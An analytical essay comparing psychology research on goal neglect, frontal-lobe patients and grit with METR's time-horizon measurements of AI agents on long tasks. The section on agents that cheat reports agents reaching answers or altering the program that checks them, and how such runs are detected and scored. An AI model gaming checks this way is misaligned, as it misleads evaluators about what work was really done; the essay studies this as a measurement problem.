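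Each trial of the main test takes less than seven seconds. A screen shows 13 pairs of letters or digits, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and the person has three instructions. The first is to read letters aloud and ignore digits. The second is to watch only the left or right side, as a message at the start directs. The third is to follow a plus or minus sign that appears briefly after the tenth pair. A plus means "watch the right side from now on", and a minus means "watch the left". On half the trials, the person has to change sides.

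Duncan and Baddeley report results for 90 adults aged 29 to 47. Fifteen of them ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they had started. They stated the rule correctly before and after those trials, so they hadn't forgotten it. Seven of the 15 began to obey it after the experimenters asked everyone to repeat the rule and questioned half the group about the sign after every trial. In a later group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone eventually obeyed the rule once the experimenters pointed out each mistake.

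The same people took Cattell's Culture Fair test, a set of shape puzzles that measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Such tests are among the best single measures of g. People who scored more than one standard deviation below average almost always neglected the sign, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average did. The overall correlation between neglect and test scores was only .38, partly because few people had such extreme scores. In the older group it was .54, while the correlation between neglect and vocabulary was just .05.

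Duncan proposes that people must select a few goals from many candidates, and that g largely reflects how well the frontal lobes do this. A shape puzzle makes a similar demand, because the right answer may have to match a pattern in outline, length and shading, and nobody tells the person to check all three. If he is right, goal neglect should be most common when a task is new, has several requirements and gives little feedback, and Duncan and colleagues found this pattern.

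Experiments that Duncan's group published in 2008 showed that how often people neglect a goal depends more on the instructions they receive than on the task they carry out. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes one in which participants compared pairs of coloured shapes. They had to press a key if the shapes matched in only one feature and do nothing if they matched in both or neither. Half the participants had also learned rules for adding numbers, although the experimenters told them that no such problems would appear. This half neglected the shape rules much more often, even though both groups did the same task.

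Duncan's group proposed that people turn instructions into a "task model", a mental outline of what to do, and that its parts compete for limited space. Bhandari and Duncan later found that extra rules increase neglect mainly when they belong to the same part of a task, and that neglect develops over the first few trials, as people try to put the rules into practice. On their revised account, fluid intelligence is largely the ability to divide a complicated task into parts and attend to the right one at the right time.

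This strongly supports a link between g and *taking up* a goal, but it is weaker support for a link between g and keeping one. In Duncan and Baddeley's experiments, people who had once obeyed the sign rarely stopped obeying it. Goal neglect is therefore like a shopkeeper never starting to check deliveries, rather than checking them until March and then stopping.

### Doubts about the link

Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017), in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, gave versions of the letter task to 151 younger and 92 older adults. Adding one or two rules made no significant difference in either group. Among younger adults, those with higher fluid intelligence neglected the sign slightly less. Among older adults, slower people neglected the sign more, and fluid intelligence no longer predicted neglect once the researchers accounted for reaction speed. Shortening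 the gap between pairs by 0.04 seconds increased neglect in older people, who may have known what to do but had too little time to do it.

Slowness can't be the whole explanation, since Duncan and Baddeley's older participants all managed the task at the standard speed after enough feedback. The extra instructions also differed. Duncan's group added a whole second task, while Iveson and colleagues added single rules, which may compete less with the other instructions.

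An earlier study, *Same task rules, different responses* (Iveson, Tanida and Saito, 2016), found no significant correlation between goal neglect and fluid intelligence in 72 students at Kyoto University. But the students were in three groups of 24, and in a group that small a correlation must reach about .4 to be significant. Students at one selective university also differ less in fluid intelligence than people in general, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

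### Working memory and attention

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also correlates with fluid intelligence. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) compared five kinds of working memory in 88 adults whose scores covered roughly the normal range.

| What people had to remember | Correlation with Culture Fair score |
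|---|---|
| Five new rules for responding to pictures | .57 |
| A sequence of places | .45 |
| A sequence of digits | .38 |
| The colours of dots | .36 |
| Words, while checking sums | .35 |

The rule test had the highest correlation, though not significantly higher than that of memory for places. People ignored a rule almost completely in 28% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those cases they could still state the rule afterwards. When Duncan and colleagues left out the rules that people had forgotten, the correlation stayed at .57.

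Single tests are noisy, which makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test is. Here that gives .57/√(.87 × .79), or about .69. Kane, Hambrick and Conway took a similar approach in 2005. They reanalysed 14 data sets from more than 3,000 young adults, using several tests of each ability, and estimated the correlation at .72. That means working memory and fluid intelligence share about half their variation, so many people could still be good at one and poor at the other.

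Burgoyne and Engle (2020) argue that the two abilities are correlated because both need attention control. In one common test, people remember a growing list of letters while solving simple equations, so they do badly if the equations distract them from the list for too long. The review *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses a similar proposal about executive function, the mental processes that hold goals in mind, suppress distractions and switch between activities. The proposal is that the common element in tests of these processes is the need to keep a goal active.

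A version of the Stroop task most closely resembles goal drift. People have to name the colour of a word's ink, even if the word is the name of another colour. In experiments by Kane and Engle in 2003, most words matched their ink, so people who read the words instead usually gave the right answer. People with low working memory capacity were more likely to slip into reading and get the rare mismatches wrong. They had started with the right goal but lost it because reading the words worked nearly as well. An agent that begins to pursue friendly e-mails instead of profit may do so for the same reason.

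Sustained attention, which declines when people watch a display for a long time, also seems to be related to fluid intelligence. In 2010, Unsworth and colleagues had people press a key whenever a counter began to run. People's slowest response times, which probably come from lapses of attention, predicted their reasoning ability better than their fastest times did. But the task measures how ready people are to respond over minutes, and someone with frequent lapses can still return to the same project every day.

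A simpler explanation for all these correlations may be that tasks requiring more mental operations correlate better with g, whether or not any of those operations involves keeping a goal. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* found that adding decisions to a basic reaction test strengthened its link with intelligence about as much as adding demands on attention did. If this explanation is right, a high correlation between g and a complicated rule test is only weak support for the constitutive claim.

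### People who could pass the tests but not run the errands

The clearest exceptions are people with frontal-lobe injuries. In 1985, the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour and part of his frontal lobes. His IQ was still well above average, and he could reason sensibly about social and moral problems. But he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, and needed hours to get ready in the morning. Choosing a restaurant could take him all evening, because he compared the menus, seating and atmosphere of each without settling on one.

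Shallice and Burgess designed two tests in 1991 for problems like these. In one, the Six Elements Test, people get two sets each of three simple kinds of work, such as arithmetic and naming pictures. They must attempt all six sets in too little time to finish them, while following rules about the order. They get no signal to switch. Doing well takes little skill at arithmetic, but people have to remember to leave a set that is going smoothly so they can attempt the others.

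The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a real shopping street. People have to buy a few ordinary things such as a loaf of brown bread, find out several facts such as the price of tomatoes, and be at a certain place 15 minutes after the start. They must also obey rules, such as not entering a shop without buying something. As with everyday errands, they choose the order themselves, and other people get in the way.

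Shallice and Burgess tested three patients with head injuries. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, all three had good IQ scores and did well on a wide range of standard tests of executive function, but had marked difficulty with two new ones. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* reports that patients with frontal injuries could say that they were supposed to switch between six tasks, but switched less than other people and broke more rules. In a Brazilian study that used an adapted version of this test, summarised in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients had difficulty following a plan but not making one.

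### Whether the patients were as intelligent as their scores

Duncan doubted that such patients had kept all their intelligence. The Wechsler scale, the usual IQ test for adults, averages many different subtests, including some that depend on knowledge learned long ago. This knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence, often survives brain damage. With Burgess's help, Duncan and Baddeley gave the Culture Fair test, which requires people to solve new problems, to three patients with frontal lobe damage. Their Wechsler IQs were 126, 130 and 128, but their Culture Fair IQs were only 87, 109 and 99, about 30 points lower on average.

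If a patient like EVR has lost much of his fluid intelligence, his failure to organise errands fits the link between goal-keeping and g. But the evidence for such a loss comes from only three patients, whom Duncan and Baddeley chose for their high Wechsler scores. Even healthy people chosen for extreme scores on one test tend to score less extremely on another, although this is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

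Most larger studies find that frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence. In *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, 25 frontal patients solved a median of 7 difficult pattern puzzles, compared with 10 for healthy people of similar age and education. But *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites work by Tranel and colleagues that found no loss on a similar kind of puzzle. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues offer an explanation in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*. Fluid intelligence depends on particular areas of the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes, which lie further back, so a group of patients with damage anywhere in the frontal lobes will include some whose reasoning is intact.

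A better test is to compare patients with healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) made this comparison for several tests of executive function. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule and then notice when it changes. Patients did badly on it, but no worse than healthy people with equally low fluid intelligence, so lower fluid intelligence explained the whole deficit.

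Weaker reasoning didn't fully explain why patients did badly on the Hotel Task, because they still did worse than healthy people who reasoned equally well. In this task, which resembles the Six Elements Test, people have 15 minutes to try five jobs involved in running a hotel. They should divide their time evenly, although each job could fill all of it. Patients also did worse than equally able reasoners at explaining proverbs and recognising social blunders. These remaining problems seemed to come from damage near the front of the right frontal lobe.

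Roca and colleagues' result is the best evidence that intelligence and goal-keeping are separable, because it doesn't rely on an IQ score that overstates intelligence. It also applies to the kind of task most like running a shop, with several unfinished jobs and no reminders. Some related results are less settled. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) lists verbal fluency, the ability to quickly produce many words of a given kind, among the deficits that fluid intelligence fully explains. But *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that frontal patients were still worse at verbal fluency and the Stroop task after a similar adjustment. Patients with damage on the left, where most people's language areas are, did worst at both, so part of the problem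 may have been with language.

### Self-discipline and school grades

Most people who fail to finish things have no brain injury. In *Self-Discipline Outdoes IQ in Predicting Academic Performance of Adolescents*, Duckworth and Seligman (2005) followed 140 American eighth-graders through a school year, then repeated the study with 164 others. In the autumn, they measured self-discipline by asking pupils, parents and teachers about it and offering pupils choices between less money now and more later. The second group also took an IQ test. In that group, self-discipline explained more than twice as much of the variation in final grades as IQ did, and it better predicted attendance and time spent on homework.

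School grades suit this comparison because they partly measure months of handing work in on time. That also makes them a poor measure of intelligence, and teachers who rate a pupil as disciplined may also grade her more generously. In later comparisons, self-control better predicted changes in report-card grades, whereas IQ better predicted changes in standardised test scores. The pupils in the 2005 study came from one magnet school, so they probably varied less in IQ than most children, which would make IQ look less important.

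Duckworth and Gross (2014) claim that self-control predicts many important outcomes at least as well as general intelligence or family background. They distinguish it from grit, which means working towards one demanding goal for years. A pupil needs self-control to keep doing her homework when her phone rings, and grit to keep training as a violinist until she is 25. Grit is therefore closer to goal coherence over long tasks.

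The evidence for grit is weaker than early reports suggested. In 2017, Credé and colleagues combined 88 samples, totalling nearly 67,000 people, and found a correlation of only .18 between grit and academic performance. Grit also correlated at .84 with conscientiousness, a long-established personality trait that includes being organised and reliable, so the two may be largely the same trait. In 2021, Zisman and Ganzach compared grit with intelligence in a representative sample of young Americans. Intelligence contributed at least 48 times as much as grit to explaining educational success and 13 times as much to explaining success at work.

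These figures don't show that persistence is useless, because they rely on grit questionnaires, in which people report whether they finish what they start. People may compare themselves with their friends or flatter themselves when they answer, whereas an IQ test measures what they can do. A fair comparison would require observing people's persistence as directly as their reasoning.

In 2019, Duckworth and colleagues reported on more than 11,000 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Cognitive ability best predicted their grades, while grit best predicted who completed the gruelling first summer of training. Cadets with higher cognitive ability were slightly less gritty on average. Selection may explain some of this negative relationship, because the academy looks for several strengths and an applicant who is weak in one needs to be strong in another. Even so, the result is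 hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence and persistence are one ability.

### What a dissociation proves

Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability survives the loss of another. EVR and the patients who failed the errands show that people can do well on intelligence tests without being able to organise an ordinary day. This has at least two possible explanations. These patients' intelligence may be intact, and they have lost a separate ability, goal coherence. Or the tests may miss part of intelligence, in which case the patients are less intelligent than their scores suggest.

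Intelligence tests probably miss the ability to stay on a goal, because the examiner sets each problem and the person never has to remember what is still unfinished. EVR could therefore do well for hours in an office where the examiner kept track of the work for him, which he couldn't do for himself at home.

Whether the missing ability is part of intelligence depends partly on the definition. By Legg and Hutter's definition, EVR became less intelligent because he achieved fewer goals. If intelligence means g, psychologists could test the question by giving a large, representative group of healthy people several tests like the Hotel Task, along with tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary. If skill at errands correlated with the other abilities about as strongly as reasoning does, it would probably be a part of general intelligence that IQ tests leave out. If the errand tests correlated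 mainly with one another and with conscientiousness, goal coherence would be better described as a separate trait.

Researchers would also need to find patients with the opposite pattern, who reason badly after brain damage but manage errands as well as before. Without such patients, sceptics can argue that any damage affects errands first because they are harder than puzzles. Woolgar and colleagues' work suggests looking among people with damage to the parietal areas that support fluid intelligence but none near the front of the right frontal lobe.

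In 2002, Manly and colleagues gave the Hotel Task to ten people with brain injuries and played a tone at irregular intervals. The tone carried no information about the jobs, and the patients only had to treat it as a prompt to think about what they were doing. With the tones, they did about as well as healthy people. They evidently had the knowledge and skill to do the task but needed reminding of the overall goal.

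The beep's effect favours the view that the patients' intelligence was largely intact, since a meaningless beep can't supply missing reasoning ability. But reminders also help people with low fluid intelligence in Duncan's letter task, and Duncan takes this as evidence that selecting goals is central to g. Testing whether the beep also raises scores on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles could help decide between the two views. If it does, the same weakness probably affects both reasoning and switching between jobs, but if it helps only with switching, it is making up for the loss of a separate ability.

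EVR is probably the best human candidate for a counterexample to the necessity claim. He could solve problems across many subjects as well as or better than most people, but he couldn't hold a job or keep a business going. A defender of the claim can answer that he kept to a goal through every test problem, and that a person who couldn't do even that would score very low. This defends the claim only for goals that last minutes. To defend it for goals that last months, one would have to say that EVR was no longer generally intelligent, and few people who had talked to him for an hour would have agreed.

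## How task length is measured

EVR did well on tests of short problems but couldn't complete a day of errands, so such tests may miss what long tasks require. The best-known attempt to measure AI performance on longer tasks is METR's time horizon. The diagnostic claim relies heavily on it, because people who say models are getting more intelligent as they finish longer tasks usually take the task lengths from METR.

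### Timing people and testing agents

METR begins by collecting a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 66 are very short, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and 5 are research problems from RE-Bench. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with results that a program can check.

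METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, so a single slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher usually estimates the length.

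Next, an agent tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from eight to sixteen. Its two adjustable numbers for each agent are the 50% horizon h and β, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

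The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1, a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent tries ten tasks at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 88% |
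| 1 hour | 6 | 66% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 34% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 12% |

The values of h and β that make these results most probable, found by computer, are 2 hours and about 0.96. For a 15-minute task, h/t is 8, so the odds of success are 8^0.96, or about 7.4 to 1, a chance of 88%. The 80% horizon is 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.96), or about 28 minutes. The 2-hour and 28-minute figures are points on the fitted curve, and the agent never tried a task of either length.

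METR's actual calculation also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

All the times in this calculation are human working times, not the agent's running time. METR says agents usually finish sooner than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would revise it many times, and they have less to look up. A 12-hour task may therefore take the agent far fewer steps than it takes a person. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent had to keep its goal in mind.

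### From minutes to a working week

METR's estimates have grown from a few minutes to many hours in three years.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
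| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The first five estimates date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which had included a penalty for steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat too high. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

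How fast the horizon grows depends on the period and the tasks measured. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old tasks. Much of this change came from lower estimates for older models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the later rise look steeper.

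METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so some people have tried to extend the series using other tests. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal index and concluded that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume the pattern continues beyond the longest tasks in METR's data.

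On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended, including some that depend on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

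A horizon of a working week fits the earlier estimates fairly well. If the horizon was 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and 40 hours for Astra in September, it doubled about every four months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and "about a working week" is a round number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

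### Too few long tasks

Before the November update, METR had little data on the task lengths that now matter most. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours.

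METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. A wide interval means the horizon depends heavily on which tasks happen to be included. For Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein on this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval was this wide partly because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to mark an upper limit.

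A few tasks can change the result a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. When METR left these out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at making programs run better, which is what these problems require.

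The estimated horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tried about ten reasonable alternatives, some of which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% or doubled their 80% horizons. A logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. This suggests that METR's data are too noisy to show how steeply each model's success declines as tasks get longer, so differences between models in the ratio of their 50% and 80% horizons deserve little weight.

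Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and undemanding standard. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar rate, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. This reply defends the trend well, but it is less useful for judging what a model can be trusted to do, since the 80% horizon has been as little as a tenth of the 50% horizon.

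### Whose hours they are

In a long critique of METR's chart, Nathan Witkin objects mainly to the human completion times. He argues that METR found many of the people through its own staff's contacts, that hourly pay gave them little reason to hurry, and that too many of the long times are guesses. If people took twice as long as they needed to, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

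METR says the people it times are skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It acknowledges that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because these people start without knowing the project. It considers a 2-hour task to be one a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Naam says a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by ten gives 72 minutes. The 12-hour figure could be right for replacing a freelancer, and the 72-minute figure for replacing the person who wrote the program.

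METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of its best estimate of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that somebody overestimated than a longer one that somebody underestimated. But when METR treated every task above eight hours as an 8-hour task, recent 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. Some stayed above eight hours because the models succeeded on more than half of the longest tasks, so the curve reached 50% beyond eight hours.

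METR's method can also make the horizons too short, because it counts only the people who succeeded. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, its length is recorded as two hours. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

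The doubling time is so stable because overestimating every task by the same factor raises the whole series without changing how fast it rises. The error affects the trend only if it changes with task length. Suppose METR recorded half-hour tasks as one hour and 4-hour tasks as sixteen. A model that advanced from one to the other would appear to have doubled its horizon four times when it had really doubled it three times, and a measured doubling time of four months should have been more than five. The opposite error is also possible. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who finished them unusually quickly, progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data and asked METR for more.

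Witkin's criticisms therefore cast more doubt on the horizon estimates than on the trend. METR reaches a similar conclusion about its own choices. Most of the alternatives it tried lowered recent 50% horizons but left them within the published intervals, and it considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

### When an agent cheats

An agent can also succeed without doing the work, for example by finding the answers or changing the program that checks them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR handled cheating. With a doubling time of four months, that range equals about a year and a half of progress.

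The earlier example shows how much a few runs can matter. Suppose the agent had actually found the answers in four of the nine 16-hour runs that METR counted as failures. Counting them as successes gives the agent five successes out of ten at that length. The fitted 50% horizon rises from 2 hours to about 5½. But the 80% horizon falls from 28 minutes to 15, even though the agent has more successes, because the curve has to be flatter to fit the new results.

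Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to learn what work a model can do, but less clearly so if the aim is to measure goal coherence. An agent that spends hours getting past obstacles to reach the answers may be keeping to a goal very well, but that goal is a high score rather than the completed task. Marking the run as either a success or an ordinary failure would not show both that the agent persisted and that it had the wrong goal.

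### Sixty easy minutes or one hard idea

Marcus's more basic objection, made with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is that how long a task takes people has no general relation to how hard it is for a machine. METR partly agrees. It calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models", but finds that, among its own tasks, models fail more often on the ones that take people longer.

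How long a task takes a person depends on at least two things, the number of steps and how hard they are. A person may spend an hour renaming sixty files, one a minute, or spend it looking for a single idea that makes a program work. An agent that handles each file correctly 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake would get all sixty right about 55% of the time. If it also has a 55% chance of finding the idea, METR's data would show the same length and success rate for both tasks.

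A better model might succeed at either task 74% of the time, and its horizon would be longer. On the files, its accuracy per step would have risen from 99% to 99.5%. On the other task, it would have become better at having ideas. Only the first kind of improvement has to do with staying on a task through many steps, and the horizon doesn't show which kind took place.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the differences between tasks matter a great deal. The model's 50% horizon on the original set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would get the same result in all six attempts on only about 3% of them. Random slips or lapses of attention would produce mixed results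 on most tasks, so GPT-5 usually seems to have failed because of something in the particular task.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the time horizon to measure goal coherence. But it doesn't rule out a loss of coherence, since some tasks may reliably lead an agent away from its goal, for example by including an obstacle that the agent always misreads.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rose. Elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

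GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so models crossed this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Ability may therefore have improved less in those years than it appears to on the chart. Growth since then has been at lengths where difficulty does increase with human time, so the flat stretch can't explain it.

### Changing the length and nothing else

To separate the two, an experiment would have to make tasks longer without making any part of them harder. The simulated shop would suit this. Each week, the agent would face one problem, such as a late delivery or a disputed refund, from a fixed set of problems that each take a person about 15 minutes. Researchers would run the shop for 1, 4, 16 or 64 weeks, with the problems in random order. Stock, money and promises to customers would carry over, so later weeks would depend on earlier ones. A run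 would count as a success if every mistake had been corrected by the end.

For comparison, a new instance of the same model would take over each week, with an accurate summary of everything it needed to know. Suppose these instances handled 97% of weeks correctly. If longer tasks were harder only because they gave more chances to make a mistake, a single agent should perform as follows.

| Weeks | Human time | Expected success |
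|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 97% |
| 4 | 1 hour | 89% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 61% |
| 64 | 16 hours | 14% |

If the single agent completed only 35% of the 16-week runs, it would be losing something as the run went on, such as its record of the business or its goal. Researchers could tell which by giving the agent a rule at the start, such as selling nothing with nuts, and repeating the rule every week in half the runs. If the agent broke the rule only in the runs without reminders, it would be losing part of its goal. If it completed 80% of the 16-week runs, it would be learning from earlier weeks or correcting its own mistakes. People would also have to do the task at every length, because they might get faster with practice and finish a 64-week run in less than 16 hours.

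A second set of tasks would keep the length at one week but make the single problem harder, so that people needed one, four or sixteen hours to solve it. An agent that performed exactly as in the table would have a 50% horizon of about 23 easy weeks, or nearly six hours of human time. The same agent might fail half the time on single problems that take people an hour, which would give it a horizon of one hour on those tasks. A test that mixed both kinds of task would usually give a figure between the two, and that figure would change with the mixture even if the agent stayed the same.

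## What task length shows about general intelligence

A time horizon mixes the length of tasks with their difficulty, but it could still be a good measure of general intelligence, even if it doesn't show why a model succeeds or fails. METR had a narrower reason for inventing it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explained that models at the time couldn't reliably do even the fairly unskilled work of a remote assistant. It thought they had more trouble stringing many actions together than finding the skill or knowledge for any single one. If that was right, the horizon should measure something that tests made of separate questions miss.

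### A general score that predicts the horizon

One way to look for that extra something is to compare the horizon with a general score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. The method resembles the one psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

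score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above its difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 10 points below it about 27%. The size of a point is arbitrary, like the size of a degree.

METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. So if a single ability determined performance on both the benchmarks and METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon should correspond to the same number of ECI points. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon.

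By this rule, a model that is ten points ahead has four times the horizon. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent growth in measured horizons. OpenAI's internal index, which uses a different set of tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months.

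If a general score predicts the horizon this well, the horizon may just be general ability expressed in hours. That would support the diagnostic claim but weaken the case that long tasks reveal a separate faculty of persistence. We could learn nearly as much from the index, even though many of its benchmarks consist of short questions.

### Two lines that rise together

The five-point rule comes from models released over several years, during which nearly everything about models improved. Suppose reasoning and persistence are each measured in points like the ECI's, and developers improve both by 14 points a year for three years. Among models released on the same day, each ability has a standard deviation of 3 points and the two are uncorrelated. Across the whole period, they would still have a correlation of about 0.94. (The shared rise of 42 points contributes a variance of 42²/12, or 147,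 and the differences between models contribute 9, so the correlation is 147/156.) Similarly, children's shoe sizes predict their vocabularies only when the children differ in age.

Comparing models of the same age would therefore add a lot. Researchers could subtract the typical values for a model's release date from its ECI score and the logarithm of its horizon, then check whether the remainders are correlated. If models that are unusually capable for their date also have unusually long horizons, the horizon is probably a proxy for general ability. A separate faculty of persistence would be a natural explanation if some models had much longer horizons than their scores predict and also did unusually well in the simulated shop and on other long tests. Every model would need the same harness, and the comparison should include small, cheap models because the best ones differ too little from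 one another.

Claude Mythos Preview may be a case where time horizon and the ECI diverge. When METR added it to the chart in May 2026, many readers thought it had leapt ahead. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that it was not far off the trend on the ECI. However, its longer horizon may not have come from persistence. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, and METR's tasks are mostly about software, which was one of the model's strengths. Its horizon was also beyond the range METR considers reliable.

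Noise makes comparisons like this difficult. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate above. Either of two models released in the same month could easily appear to have the longer horizon just by chance.

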